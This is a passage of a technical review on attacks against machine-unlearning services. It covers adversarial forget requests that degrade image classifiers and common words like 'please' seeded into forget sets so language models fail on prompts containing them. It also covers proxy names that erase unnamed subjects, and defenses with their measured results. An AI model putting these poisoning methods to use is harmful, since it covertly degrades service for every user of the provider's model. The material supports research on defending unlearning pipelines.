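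A different attack was far more effective. The attacker used only the service's answers to queries to make small changes to the airplanes until the classifier was almost undecided between two classes. The model recognized 81.7% of new airplanes after an honest request to forget 400 airplanes, but only about 29.5% after the attack. With 2,000 images, accuracy on airplanes fell to about 2%, compared with about 71% after an honest request. The attacker could also influence which errors the model made. When the changes moved the airplanes toward "cat", the model labeled up to 378 of 1,000 test airplanes as cats, compared with 5 after an honest request.

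Hu, Wang and colleagues reason that images the model is undecided about are more informative to it. A simpler explanation may be that these images produce a stronger push. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class for an ordinary airplane image, the push is 0.05, but if it is split evenly between two classes, the push is 0.5. Their main unlearning method includes gradient ascent on the submitted images, so it would magnify the effect of an uncertain image much as GA did with an unknown fact. On CIFAR-100, however, the attack lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

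Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, searched directly for images that would do the most damage when unlearned. The attacker simulates the unlearning step, measures how much it harms the model's performance on the rest of the data, and adjusts the submitted images to increase the harm. They tested GA and two variants with retain terms on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using requests of 10 to 100 images. Requests this small took only one unlearning step, so the damage did not come from running GA for too long.

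With full access to the model's internals, the attack lowered accuracy on retained CIFAR-10 images by more than 90 percentage points on average, compared with an honest request of the same size. On ImageNet, the average drop was 32 points with ten images and 97 with a hundred. In the worst cases, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The retain terms barely helped, and the attack still worked when the attacker prepared it for a different one of the three methods than the one actually used.

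An attacker without access to the model's internals would do less damage. The black-box attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 39 points with ten images and by 12 with a hundred. Huang and colleagues also report a black-box test accuracy of 8.5%, which doesn't fit these figures. This attack still assumes that the attacker can learn how much damage each candidate request would do after unlearning, which a real service is unlikely to reveal. A more realistic attacker would prepare the images on a similar model. This lowered the target model's accuracy by an average of 48 points with ten images, but by less than 4 with a hundred.

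Most of the submitted images were slightly altered training images. The black-box attack also worked from other starting points. It lowered accuracy by 67 points with ten images when the search started from random pixels, and by 31 points when it started from CIFAR-100 photographs. These images were unfamiliar to the model, but the attacker had also optimized them to cause harm, so the experiments do not measure how much damage arbitrary unfamiliar images would do.

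### Checks that failed

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a service could recognize the altered images. The service could store a hash of each training image, a short code computed from its contents, and reject anything too different. But it has to tolerate small differences, because an honest user may send a recompressed copy of a photograph. On most checks, malicious images with small changes scored closer to the originals than recompressed copies did. Comparing pixels with the full training set did not solve the problem either. Hu, Wang and colleagues had also considered membership inference, but judged it resource-intensive, inaccurate and least effective on models that generalize well.

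The most promising defense was to use each submitted image only to find the closest training image, and to unlearn that one instead. This keeps altered images out of the unlearning run, but the attacker can still choose which genuine images to submit. Among 3,000 random selections of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images, the worst produced an error rate of 30.9% on retained data after GA, compared with 3.8% for a normal request.

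### What carries over to language models

The accuracy figures do not carry over to language models, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. Their attack makes tiny changes to pixels, while text changes only by whole tokens, and a reader can often notice a strange word more easily than a slightly altered pixel. But subjects are easier to mix in text, because one passage can discuss two people without blending them.

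The weakness carries over to language models because GA makes its largest updates on text that the model does not expect. The TOFU experiment shows that an attacker can exploit this with ordinary, readable facts, without any optimization. Honest requests also vary more in text than in images, so a defense cannot require them to match the training data strictly.

Replacing the submission with trusted material seems more practical. A provider could use the sender's text only to find matching training documents, or use only the sender's name and build the forget set from the model's own answers, as CONFS does. The provider could also check the model's confidence in each submitted answer before unlearning and discard those with low confidence. This check needs no training data and would have removed most of the unknown facts in the TOFU experiment.

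A confidence check would not stop someone from submitting text that the model predicts well for other reasons. Common words and stock phrases would pass it easily, so an attacker might plant them in the forget set.

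## Attack tests with common words planted in the forget set

An attacker who writes the forget text can seed it with a common, harmless word, such as "please". After unlearning, the model still answers ordinary questions, but its answers become much worse whenever a prompt contains that word. The attacker needs only the seeded forget set. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on two open models and named it the Stealthy Attack.

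### Why a planted word becomes a signal

A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so the forget loss depends on the whole prefix. Suppose the forget set contains the question "Can you please explain what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in?" Gradient ascent (GA) makes the answer token "historical" less likely after this prefix, but the loss doesn't distinguish the relevant word "Montenegro" from the irrelevant word "please". Ren and colleagues argue that the model learns to treat words from the forget text as signals to invent an answer or respond as if it knew nothing.

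The last-layer formula shows how a repeated word gains influence. Suppose that the internal state before each answer is $s_i + v$, where $s_i$ reflects the content of question $i$ and $v$ is what the planted word adds. If $v$ is at right angles to the content, one GA step on the seeded questions changes the logits for a new prompt with state $s' + v$ by

$$\eta \sum_i (p_i - e_{y_i})\big(\langle s_i, s'\rangle + \|v\|^2\big).$$

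For a prompt on an unrelated subject, the first inner product may be small or negative, but $\|v\|^2$ is the same positive number for every seeded question, so its effect adds up. The $\|v\|^2$ term disappears if the new prompt does not contain the word.

A retain set can cancel this effect only if it contains the same word, and Ren and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees it will. If "please" appears in a third of the forget questions and almost none of the retained ones, its presence reliably indicates that the forget loss applies. The model can then lower its total loss with one rule about "please" instead of separate rules for each author.

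Yoon and colleagues also found evidence that unlearning strongly affects the words around a fact. They gave an unlearned model the opening of the expected answer and left out only the forgotten author's name. The model supplied the name about 90% of the time, more often than when it had to write the whole sentence.

One possible remedy is to apply the forget loss only to words that carry the target information. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) does this by giving each token a weight between 0 and 1. Correct labels for the important tokens substantially improved the balance between forgetting and retention, but such labels are often expensive or unavailable. Token weights may also fail against a seeded request. In question-and-answer data, the loss usually applies only to the answer, so a word planted in the question has no loss to reduce but still affects the update.

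### Results on fictitious authors

Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on TOFU. They reworded about a third of the forget questions to include "please", and the added words made up about 2% of the tokens. They then unlearned the set with gradient difference (GD), negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain loss, and training on "I don't know" answers.

The table compares an honest request with a seeded one when the model has to forget 10% of the authors. All scores are ROUGE-L recall, averaged over five runs. The last two columns average the results on retained fictitious authors, real authors and world facts.

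| | Forget set, honest → seeded | Ordinary prompts, honest → seeded | Prompts with "please", honest → seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.005 → 0.008 | 0.702 → 0.752 | 0.683 → 0.160 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.199 → 0.225 | 0.734 → 0.765 | 0.732 → 0.217 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.023 → 0.029 | 0.549 → 0.574 | 0.496 → 0.164 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.426 → 0.378 | 0.405 → 0.056 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.027 → 0.068 | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.556 → 0.012 |
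| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.025 → 0.027 | 0.499 → 0.515 | 0.437 → 0.192 |

After an honest request, adding "please" to a prompt lowered the score by at most 0.06. The seeded request therefore caused nearly all of the damage in the last column for all three methods.

These models would pass both standard checks unless the test questions contained the planted word. They had forgotten the target about as well as after an honest request, and in five of the six cases their scores on ordinary prompts were slightly higher. Users often write "please", so they would probably complain soon after release, but the provider might not connect the complaints with a forget request.

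The effect varied widely between runs for Llama with GD. The standard deviation of the 0.160 score was 0.188, so some runs must have left the model almost useless on these prompts while at least one did much less damage. Mistral with NPO did consistently badly, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Smaller requests did less harm. When NPO was used to make Llama forget 5% of the authors, the score on prompts with "please" fell only from 0.741 to 0.552. Ren and colleagues suggest that the larger request did more damage because it required more update steps.

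The planted word can make a model's answers worse without erasing much of its knowledge. With "I don't know" training on Llama, written answers to prompts with "please" became much worse, but the average probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.594 to 0.561, so the word seems mainly to have triggered refusals. GD did deeper damage, lowering the same probability from 0.521 to 0.291.

Stopping early would not achieve forgetting without harming prompts that contain "please", because Ren and colleagues found that scores on both the forget set and those prompts began to fall between the 10th and 20th steps, at about the same point. Repeating the test with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, did not prevent the harm either. With GD, Llama's score on prompts with "please" fell from 0.737 to 0.093, while its score on the forget set was still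 0.354. The attack therefore did more damage to ordinary questions containing the planted word than to the text it was meant to remove.

### Results on real people

A request about one person is closer to what a real service would receive. In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues used RWKU's texts about celebrities. The model had to forget one celebrity, and text about another served as the retain set. It then answered questions about a third. The planted word was "then", and the added words made up about 1% of the tokens. The scores below are for questions about the third celebrity that contained "then".

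| | Before unlearning | Honest request | Seeded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.775 | 0.607 | 0.415 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.775 | 0.450 | 0.382 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.812 | 0.589 | 0.289 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.812 | 0.536 | 0.392 |

Unlearning from an honest request alone did considerable damage, perhaps because the retain set covered only one other person. With GD, the planted word more than doubled the drop in score. With NPO on Llama, most of the drop came from ordinary collateral forgetting. On questions without "then", scores after the planted and honest requests differed by at most 0.05.

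### Forget words that act as triggers without an attacker

Words from a benign forget set can accidentally have a similar effect. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then tested the model on MMLU. In each question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. If anything, this should make the question slightly easier, because the new option is usually absurd.

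The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the nine methods Dang and colleagues tested. KL and MSE are retain losses that keep the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's. DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forget text. The last column shows accuracy with random noise added during unlearning, the remedy they propose.

| | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget word | With forget word, after noise |
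|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO with KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO with MSE | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO with MSE | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The unlearned models lost at most five points on ordinary MMLU questions. Accuracy fell much further when the options included the forget word, and DPO with MSE did no better than guessing. Representation misdirection (RMU) was less fragile than the methods that lower the probability of the forget text, but it still lost more than 12 points.

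Dang and colleagues compared two-word phrases from the forget set and found that those closest in meaning to their source documents did the most damage. An everyday word would normally be a weak trigger by this measure, which fits the small effect of "please" after honest requests. Planting the word makes it a stronger trigger by tying it to the forget set through frequency instead of meaning.

A smaller model showed the same fault on natural questions. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They then asked it unrelated questions that shared a word with the disaster, such as how deep the ocean trench Challenger Deep is.

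| | General knowledge | Unrelated questions with a shared word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86% | 70% |
| GD | 64% | 42% |
| NPO | 85% | 58% |
| RMU | 84% | 56% |

With NPO and RMU, accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points on questions with a shared word and by only one or two points on general knowledge, so the word itself probably caused most of the loss. With GD, accuracy fell about equally on both, which looks more like a general decline. Every capitalized "Challenger" affected the RMU model, but the lowercase word did not. When asked which letter of "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time, the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

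Peleg and colleagues then trained with a richer dataset whose retain set included questions of this kind. GD's average score on all retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, while NPO's fell from 40.8% to 39.8%. The new dataset also added other kinds of forget and retain questions, so GD's improvement cannot be attributed to the shared-word questions alone. But those questions address the cause directly, because a word that also appears in retained questions no longer indicates that the model should forget.

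### Adding noise during unlearning

Dang and colleagues model a forget word as a small random shift in the model's internal state. If the shift has variance $\eta$ in every direction (here $\eta$ is not a step size), the output moves by random noise with covariance $\eta J^\top J$, where $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to the state. A method that pushes forget text further from its normal state should therefore leave the model more fragile. When they increased the size of RMU's random target, accuracy on questions containing the forget word did fall.

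The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes the retain loss by adding a little random noise to one layer of the frozen original model as it processes retained text, so the targets vary slightly from step to step. This should make the model being trained less sensitive to small shifts in its internal state, including those that forget words cause.

Across the nine methods, the noise recovered between about a fifth and nine tenths of the lost accuracy, and scores on ordinary MMLU questions barely changed. Standard regularization was less reliable, and weight decay sometimes made the models more fragile. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, appeared to help NPO with MSE, but that model had hardly forgotten anything, since its WMDP accuracy stayed at 51.9%.

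The noise also improved accuracy on real questions close to the forget set. On MMLU's college biology exam, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B unlearned with RMU from 34.7% to 60.4%. Accuracy on WMDP rose too, from 31.4% to 34.6%, so a small part of the gain may come from weaker forgetting.

The theoretical case for the remedy is weaker than the experimental one. Dang and colleagues derive an approximate probability that the noise cancels a forget word's effect on the loss. This probability never exceeds one half, and it approaches one half as the noise grows, which would also happen if the noise were simply much larger than the word's effect.

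Models trained with noise also relearned the forgotten material faster when retrained on it. The provider has to tune the noise level for each model and method, and the noise did not help when the unlearning was much too weak or too strong. Dang and colleagues tested the noise on words from honest forget sets, so it is unclear how well it would work against an attacker who repeats a word on purpose.

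### Scope-aware unlearning

Ren and colleagues designed their own defense against seeded requests. Suppose a user asks, "What genre does Montenegro write in, and where is the Eiffel Tower?" After ordinary unlearning, the model may fail both parts, because neither the forget loss nor the retain loss covers a prompt that mixes the two kinds of question. Scope-aware unlearning adds such prompts to the training. It joins a forget prompt $x_f$ to a retained prompt $x_r$ and trains the model to give the normal answer $y_r$ to the retained part:

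$$L_u + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_f \oplus x_r)\big].$$

$L_u$ is the original unlearning objective, $\oplus$ joins the two prompts, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The provider doesn't have to know which word the attacker planted. If a third of the forget prompts contain "please", then a third of the joined prompts contain it too, and the model has to answer those normally. The word is then a much less reliable sign that the model should forget.

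The table shows the results on seeded requests to forget 10% of the authors. The last column gives the share of the attack's damage that the defense repaired. The baseline is an honest request without the defense.

| | Forget set | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with "please" | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.199 | 0.750 | 0.684 | all |
| Llama, NPO | 0.256 | 0.763 | 0.734 | all |
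| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.029 | 0.689 | 0.596 | all |
| Mistral, GD | 0.005 | 0.410 | 0.216 | 46% |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.007 | 0.438 | 0.198 | 34% |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.029 | 0.455 | 0.373 | 74% |

On Llama, the defense fully repaired the damage, but with GD the score on the forget set rose from 0.008 to 0.199. Ren and colleagues appear to have given the new term a weight of 12 here. With a weight of 2, the score on the forget set was only 0.020 when forgetting 5% of the authors, but the score on prompts with "please" also recovered less, to 0.558. The provider may have to choose between protecting other users and forgetting thoroughly.

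A retrained model would also have a forget score above zero, because its guesses would share some words with the reference answers. ROUGE-L alone cannot distinguish this overlap from a leaked fact, so a score of 0.199 does not prove that the model still retains facts about the authors.

On Mistral, the defense was only partly effective, and it sometimes harmed ordinary prompts. With NPO, it repaired about a third of the attack's damage but lowered the score on ordinary prompts from 0.584 to 0.438, so the provider would give every user somewhat worse answers.

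On RWKU, the defense used a larger weight on the new term and restored most of the performance lost to the planted word. Mistral with GD scored 0.797 on questions with "then", higher than the 0.589 it scored after an honest request. Ren and colleagues suggest that the new term trains the model further on retained text, which helps more when the forget and retain sets are very different.

### Anomaly detection and further training

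Ren and colleagues also tried two defenses from work on poisoned training data. The first, anomaly detection, removed the one-third of forget examples with the highest prediction loss before unlearning. The second ran unlearning on the full seeded set and then trained the model further on clean questions about other invented authors. The table averages the results of GD, NPO and "I don't know" training when forgetting 10% of the authors.

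| | Llama: forget set | Llama: prompts with "please" | Mistral: forget set | Mistral: prompts with "please" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest request | 0.076 | 0.637 | 0.017 | 0.466 |
| Seeded, no defense | 0.087 | 0.180 | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| Seeded, anomaly detection | 0.124 | 0.336 | 0.072 | 0.181 |
| Seeded, further training | 0.343 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.213 |
| Seeded, scope-aware | 0.161 | 0.671 | 0.014 | 0.262 |

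Anomaly detection recovered only about a third of the damage on Llama and a quarter on Mistral. A polite question is ordinary text, so the planted word hardly raises the prediction loss.

Further training helped Llama more, but it also brought back some of the forgotten material. On Mistral, the score on the forget set recovered more than the score on prompts with "please". For Mistral with NPO, the score on those prompts stayed near zero even after further training.

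Besides looking for high prediction loss, a provider could compare how often everyday words appear in the forget and retain sets, since "please" would stand out in this experiment. After unlearning, it could also rerun its usual exam with the forget set's most common words added to the questions. Ren and colleagues tested neither check. An attacker could make both harder by spreading the change over several words.

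Li, Zhang and colleagues cite this attack as a reason for providers to accept only a name.

### How far the results extend

The strongest results required large requests. Forgetting 10% of TOFU means forgetting 400 questions, 20 times as many as one author's request would cover. In the RWKU experiment, a request about one person was enough, but the damage was smaller, and the provider's retain set covered only one other person. A commercial provider would probably use a much broader retain set, which would contain common words such as "please" and "then" many times. This could weaken the attack considerably, but Ren and colleagues did not measure the effect.

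Both models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and results may differ between facts that a large model has learned from many documents and TOFU's invented ones. All the attack tests used methods that fine-tune the model on the forget text, and none used RMU. The accidental triggers found after RMU suggest that it has a related weakness, but they do not show how a model unlearned with RMU would respond to a planted common word.

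Ren and colleagues did not test scope-aware unlearning against an attacker who knows that the provider uses it. No independent replication of the attack or adaptive test of the defense appears to have been published by December 2026. As tested, the attack only makes answers worse, whereas an attacker who wants a particular answer needs a deliberately planted trigger.

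## Attack tests that delete one subject by naming others

In corpus-free unlearning, the requester supplies only a name or a one-line description, and the provider writes the forget set without needing the requester's text or the original training data. This prevents the requester from planting words in the forget set. But the requester still chooses which names to submit, and Li, Zhu and colleagues found that this choice can be enough to damage the model's knowledge of a subject that no request mentions.

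### How a name becomes a forget set

MAGE, the corpus-free system of Li, Zhang and colleagues, starts from the items that recur in the model's answers about the named person. For celebrities, an item must appear in at least two of ten answers. MAGE then queries the model about how each item relates to the person, and the answers add further items to form a network of associations.

MAGE follows the stronger links in this network and has the model turn each linked pair into a question whose answer is the person's name. One example is "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" The forget loss applies only to the answer, "Taylor Swift". Links that don't include the target produce questions about its neighbors, with answers such as "Ed Sheeran", which can serve as retain data.

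This design prevents a sender from seeding the forget set with common words, adding another person's data or hiding a trigger in the text, but Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test these protections against an attacker.

The comparison of MAGE with RWKU's own forget sets, which come from Wikipedia and GPT-4, covered eight celebrities and used Llama-2-7B-Chat. TriviaQA tests general trivia.

| | Target | Neighbors | TriviaQA | MMLU |
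|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.424 |
| GA, RWKU's forget set | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.368 | 0.397 |
| GA, MAGE | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 | 0.413 |
| NPO, RWKU's forget set | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 | 0.412 |
| GD, RWKU's forget set | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.371 | 0.398 |
| GD, MAGE | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 | 0.416 |

MAGE made the model forget more about the target with all three methods, but it also did a lot of damage to other knowledge. With negative preference optimization (NPO), scores fell by 0.348 on the target and 0.286 on its neighbors, and the trivia score fell by more than half. The MMLU score again barely changed.

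A self-written forget set can also be incomplete. For one of TOFU's fictitious authors, MAGE recovered the birthplace, a literary prize and several books but missed the parents' jobs. False statements seem to matter less. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the forget set from 0% to 100%, the results under gradient ascent (GA) hardly changed. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that traced damage to unknown facts, because a model can be confident in a false answer.

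Requests that name works are even harder to handle. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests for a model to stop reproducing the text of named songs or books. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review, so a provider that looks only for lyrics pages will miss most copies. Each test request named 50 works. After the researchers searched training corpora for matching text and ran UNDIAL on what they found, the models could reproduce 85% to 98% fewer passages from the named works, depending on the search method, but also 79% to 87% fewer from works that nobody had named. Using the exact test passages as the forget set did not make the deletion selective either.

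### How an attacker finds overlapping subjects

In experiments by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the provider builds the forget set from the information stored in the model about each named subject, so the attacker supplies only names. The attacker looks for permitted subjects whose internal representations overlap with the target's.

To measure overlap, Li, Zhu and colleagues put two names into the same questions and compare the model's internal states at the name, layer by layer. The similarity between raw states is misleading because nearly all of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, if the first coordinate of every state is 100, only the second can distinguish subjects, yet the states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Whitening rescales the space so that shared directions no longer dominate. In this example, it turns the two states into (1, 1) and (1,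 −1), whose similarity is zero.

Two subjects count as overlapping if their similarity after whitening reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker leaves out subjects that overlap with almost everything, since deleting those would damage the whole model and might alert the provider.

Hu and colleagues used a similar measure in their work on model editing, and their strongest pairs were visibly related. In GPT-J, a few such pairs scored 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. Li, Zhu and colleagues searched a much larger pool and found 10,078 strongly overlapping pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the names in these pairs had an average letter overlap of 0.07 and an average similarity in meaning of 0.66, so a reviewer looking for obvious relatives of a protected subject would probably miss many of them. The pairs from general knowledge had more similar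 names, with a letter overlap of 0.26.

It is less clear what the overlap represents. For 30 pairs of social-group targets and their proxies, similarity was almost exactly 1 when the model read the bare names, but only 0.26 when the names appeared in questions. Pairs that included an unrelated subject scored 0.13 in questions. The near-perfect similarity for bare names may therefore reflect how the model processes a name without context more than it reflects shared knowledge.

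### Damage to subjects nobody named

The attack tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The targets were general subjects, biomedical terms and terms for social groups. The attacker could choose proxies from 100,000 subjects in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. The models knew every subject before unlearning. Afterwards, they answered three questions about each subject: what it is, which category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A larger language model graded their answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

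The table shows how far the average grade fell when the attacker could read the model's internals. The last column gives the drop for the same targets after a request to forget the same number of randomly chosen subjects.

| | Targets | Requested subjects | Unrelated subjects | Targets, random request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general, GA | 0.344 | 0.453 | 0.172 | 0.023 |
| Llama, general, NPO | 0.357 | 0.536 | 0.117 | 0.005 |
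| Llama, biomedical, GA | 0.325 | 0.288 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| Llama, biomedical, NPO | 0.388 | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Llama, social groups, GA | 0.569 | 0.405 | 0.093 | 0.060 |
| Llama, social groups, NPO | 0.536 | 0.420 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| Qwen, general, GA | 0.145 | 0.158 | 0.077 | 0.043 |
| Qwen, general, NPO | 0.155 | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Qwen, biomedical, GA | 0.242 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
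| Qwen, biomedical, NPO | 0.358 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Qwen, social groups, GA | 0.276 | 0.182 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| Qwen, social groups, NPO | 0.273 | 0.199 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0.331 | 0.287 | 0.082 | 0.052 |

The largest drop was for social groups on Llama with GA, where the targets' average grade fell from 0.850 to 0.281. In its wrong answers, the model described death as a 2008 video game and Italian as a programming language.

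In eight of the twelve cases, the targets lost more than the subjects the provider was asked to delete. This may be partly because several proxies can overlap with the same target, so their effects add up. On Llama, the drop for social-group targets grew from 0.117 with one proxy per target to 0.417 with sixteen, but on Qwen, extra proxies made almost no difference.

The damage was sometimes less selective than the grades suggest. After GA on Llama's general subjects, the model's average loss per token on its own earlier answers about unrelated subjects was 30.7, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. The grades for those subjects fell by only 0.172, presumably because the model could often still answer acceptably in other words.

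### Whether the overlap causes the damage

The random requests had the same number of names and the same form of question as the attack requests, so neither explains the result. But Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the requests by size, not by how much the model forgot about the requested subjects. If the model forgot less after the random requests, the targets would have lost less for that reason alone. In a separate test on social groups with GA, the requested subjects lost 0.033 after one pass over the forget set and 0.800 after eight, while the targets lost 0.066 and 0.855.

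The damage to unrelated subjects roughly indicates how strongly each request changed the model. On Llama, random requests lowered grades for unrelated subjects by only 0.005 on average, compared with 0.097 for proxy requests. The random requests may have barely changed the model, so comparing the two on Llama provides little evidence about overlap. The comparison is fairer on Qwen, where unrelated subjects lost 0.050 after random requests and 0.068 after proxy requests, while the targets lost 0.062 and 0.242. Overlap therefore probably explains much of the damage to targets on Qwen, although a better control would continue the random unlearning until the requested subjects had lost as much as those in the proxy requests.

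The targets and the unrelated subjects also came from different sources. On Llama, even random requests hurt the targets by 0.042, compared with 0.005 for the unrelated subjects, so words such as "women" or "child" may simply be easier to damage than the typical Wikidata entry.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, held the amount of forgetting fixed and varied how much biology overlapped with other knowledge inside the model. They trained six small models on the English Wikipedia. In the final phase of training, articles on biology could update only a small reserved group of parameters. This phase ranged from none of the training to all of it, and the longer it lasted, the less the knowledge overlapped.

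They then removed biology from each model and compared the models once their loss on biology text had risen by the same amount. With a weighted form of gradient difference and with representation misdirection (RMU), the loss on other text rose about four times as much in the model with the most overlap as in the models with the least. With a third method, which pushes the parameters away from their original values, the ratio was only 1.3, a difference within the margin of error.

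This is good evidence that overlap is one cause of collateral forgetting, although the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. The models had only 254 million parameters, and the overlap was between whole fields. The experiment does not show that whitened similarity between two names predicts which subjects deletion will damage.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found a weaker link for individual facts. Before unlearning, models more easily recalled facts that had many strong connections to other facts. After GA with a retain loss, this relationship reversed in all eight combinations of model and subject area, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25. The paper attributes the reversal to GA repeatedly changing the parameters that connected facts share. This would also help an attacker who names several overlapping subjects at once.

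### Closed models and the number of permitted names

Li, Zhu and colleagues attacked Qwen-2.5-7B without reading its internals by choosing proxies with the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model. The targets lost 0.123 on average with proxies from the smaller version and 0.221 with those from the larger, compared with 0.242 when the attacker used Qwen-2.5-7B itself. Even the smaller version's proxies did about twice as much damage as random requests. This method requires access to the internals of a model from the same family, which outsiders do not have for every closed model. The experiments did not test proxies chosen with a model from a different family.

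A longer list of permitted subjects exposes more targets. With 10,000 permitted subjects, the overlap measure found a proxy on Llama for 273 biomedical targets and 63 social-group targets. With 100,000, it found one for 1,069 biomedical targets and 86 social-group targets. A private person with one valid name has no such list. Larger models may also be less exposed, because Hu and colleagues found weaker overlap in them.

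Honest users could cause the same damage by accident if their subjects overlap with someone else's. Random requests have a small effect on average, which suggests the damage would usually be mild.

### Checking for overlap and repairing the damage

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a defense called superposition-aware unlearning protection, which adds one stage before the unlearning method and one after it, without changing the method itself.

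Before unlearning, the provider measures the overlap between the requested subjects and a list of protected ones, and flags the protected subjects that overlap. After unlearning, it retrains the model to answer questions about the flagged subjects. At the same time, it continues gradient ascent on the overlapping requested subjects, trains on unrelated subjects to keep the model stable, and pushes the model's internal states for requested subjects away from those for flagged ones.

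The repair also modifies the gradient. Let $g_V$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on the flagged subjects and $g_U$ the gradient on the requested ones. By the inner-product rule, a training step along $-g_V$ also restores the requested subjects if the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case, the defense removes the shared part:

$$g_V' = g_V - \frac{\langle g_V, g_U\rangle}{\|g_U\|^2}\, g_U.$$

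If $g_V = (2, 1)$ and $g_U = (1, 0)$, then $g_V' = (0, 1)$. A small step along this direction helps the flagged subjects without changing the loss on the requested ones. If $g_V$ were $(2, 0)$, $g_V'$ would be zero, and the provider could not restore the flagged subjects without also restoring the requested ones. The correction is exact only for very small steps, so the requested subjects can partly recover over many steps.

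The table shows the results on Llama. The last two columns compare the changes with the damage to the targets and the loss on the requested subjects before the repair.

| | Targets, before → after repair | Requested subjects, before → after repair | Damage repaired | Deletion undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, GA | 0.498 → 0.800 | 0.377 → 0.590 | 88% | 47% |
| General, NPO | 0.485 → 0.740 | 0.294 → 0.585 | 71% | 54% |
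| Biomedical, GA | 0.505 → 0.810 | 0.522 → 0.655 | 94% | 46% |
| Biomedical, NPO | 0.442 → 0.785 | 0.463 → 0.620 | 88% | 45% |
| Social groups, GA | 0.281 → 0.781 | 0.382 → 0.460 | 88% | 19% |
| Social groups, NPO | 0.314 → 0.751 | 0.367 → 0.460 | 82% | 22% |

The defense repaired most of the damage, but for general and biomedical subjects it also undid about half of the requested deletion. On Qwen, it repaired 50% to 78% of the damage and undid at most 38% of the deletion. But the subjects requested for deletion from Qwen still had grades above 0.6 before the repair, so there was less deletion to undo.

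A simpler defense is to test the protected subjects after unlearning and retrain the model on those that got worse. Li, Zhu and colleagues tried this on Llama with NPO. For general subjects, retraining restored the targets to 0.797, but it also raised the requested subjects to 0.745, close to their original 0.830. With one question per subject, the test also failed to flag 25% to 35% of the subjects that the overlap measure had marked as vulnerable. Some of these may not have been damaged, so this is not a true miss rate.

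### Protecting one subject while deleting another

Retraining without the requested data would satisfy both sides. The conflict arises because the provider instead modifies an already trained model, in which the two subjects share parameters.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, proved a limit of this kind for image generators. Let $\kappa$ be the share of a concept's internal region that other concepts also occupy, and $\varepsilon$ the highest probability with which the erased concept may still appear for any prompt. Erasing it must then change the internal states for other concepts by an average of at least

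$$\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the generated images respond to such changes. With the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, raising the overlap from 0.27 to 0.89 more than triples the minimum change. In their tests, one thorough erasure method scored 32 out of 100 for preserving related concepts when it erased castles, which had an overlap of 0.27, and only 2 when it erased dogs, at 0.89.

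The proof assumes that erasure has to move the internal states by some minimum distance, and it counts any movement as damage, even if the images stay good. It does not cover language models. The superposition-aware defense is meant to avoid the conflict by moving only the states of the subjects requested for removal. It reduced the measured overlap almost to zero, but knowledge of those subjects still came back.

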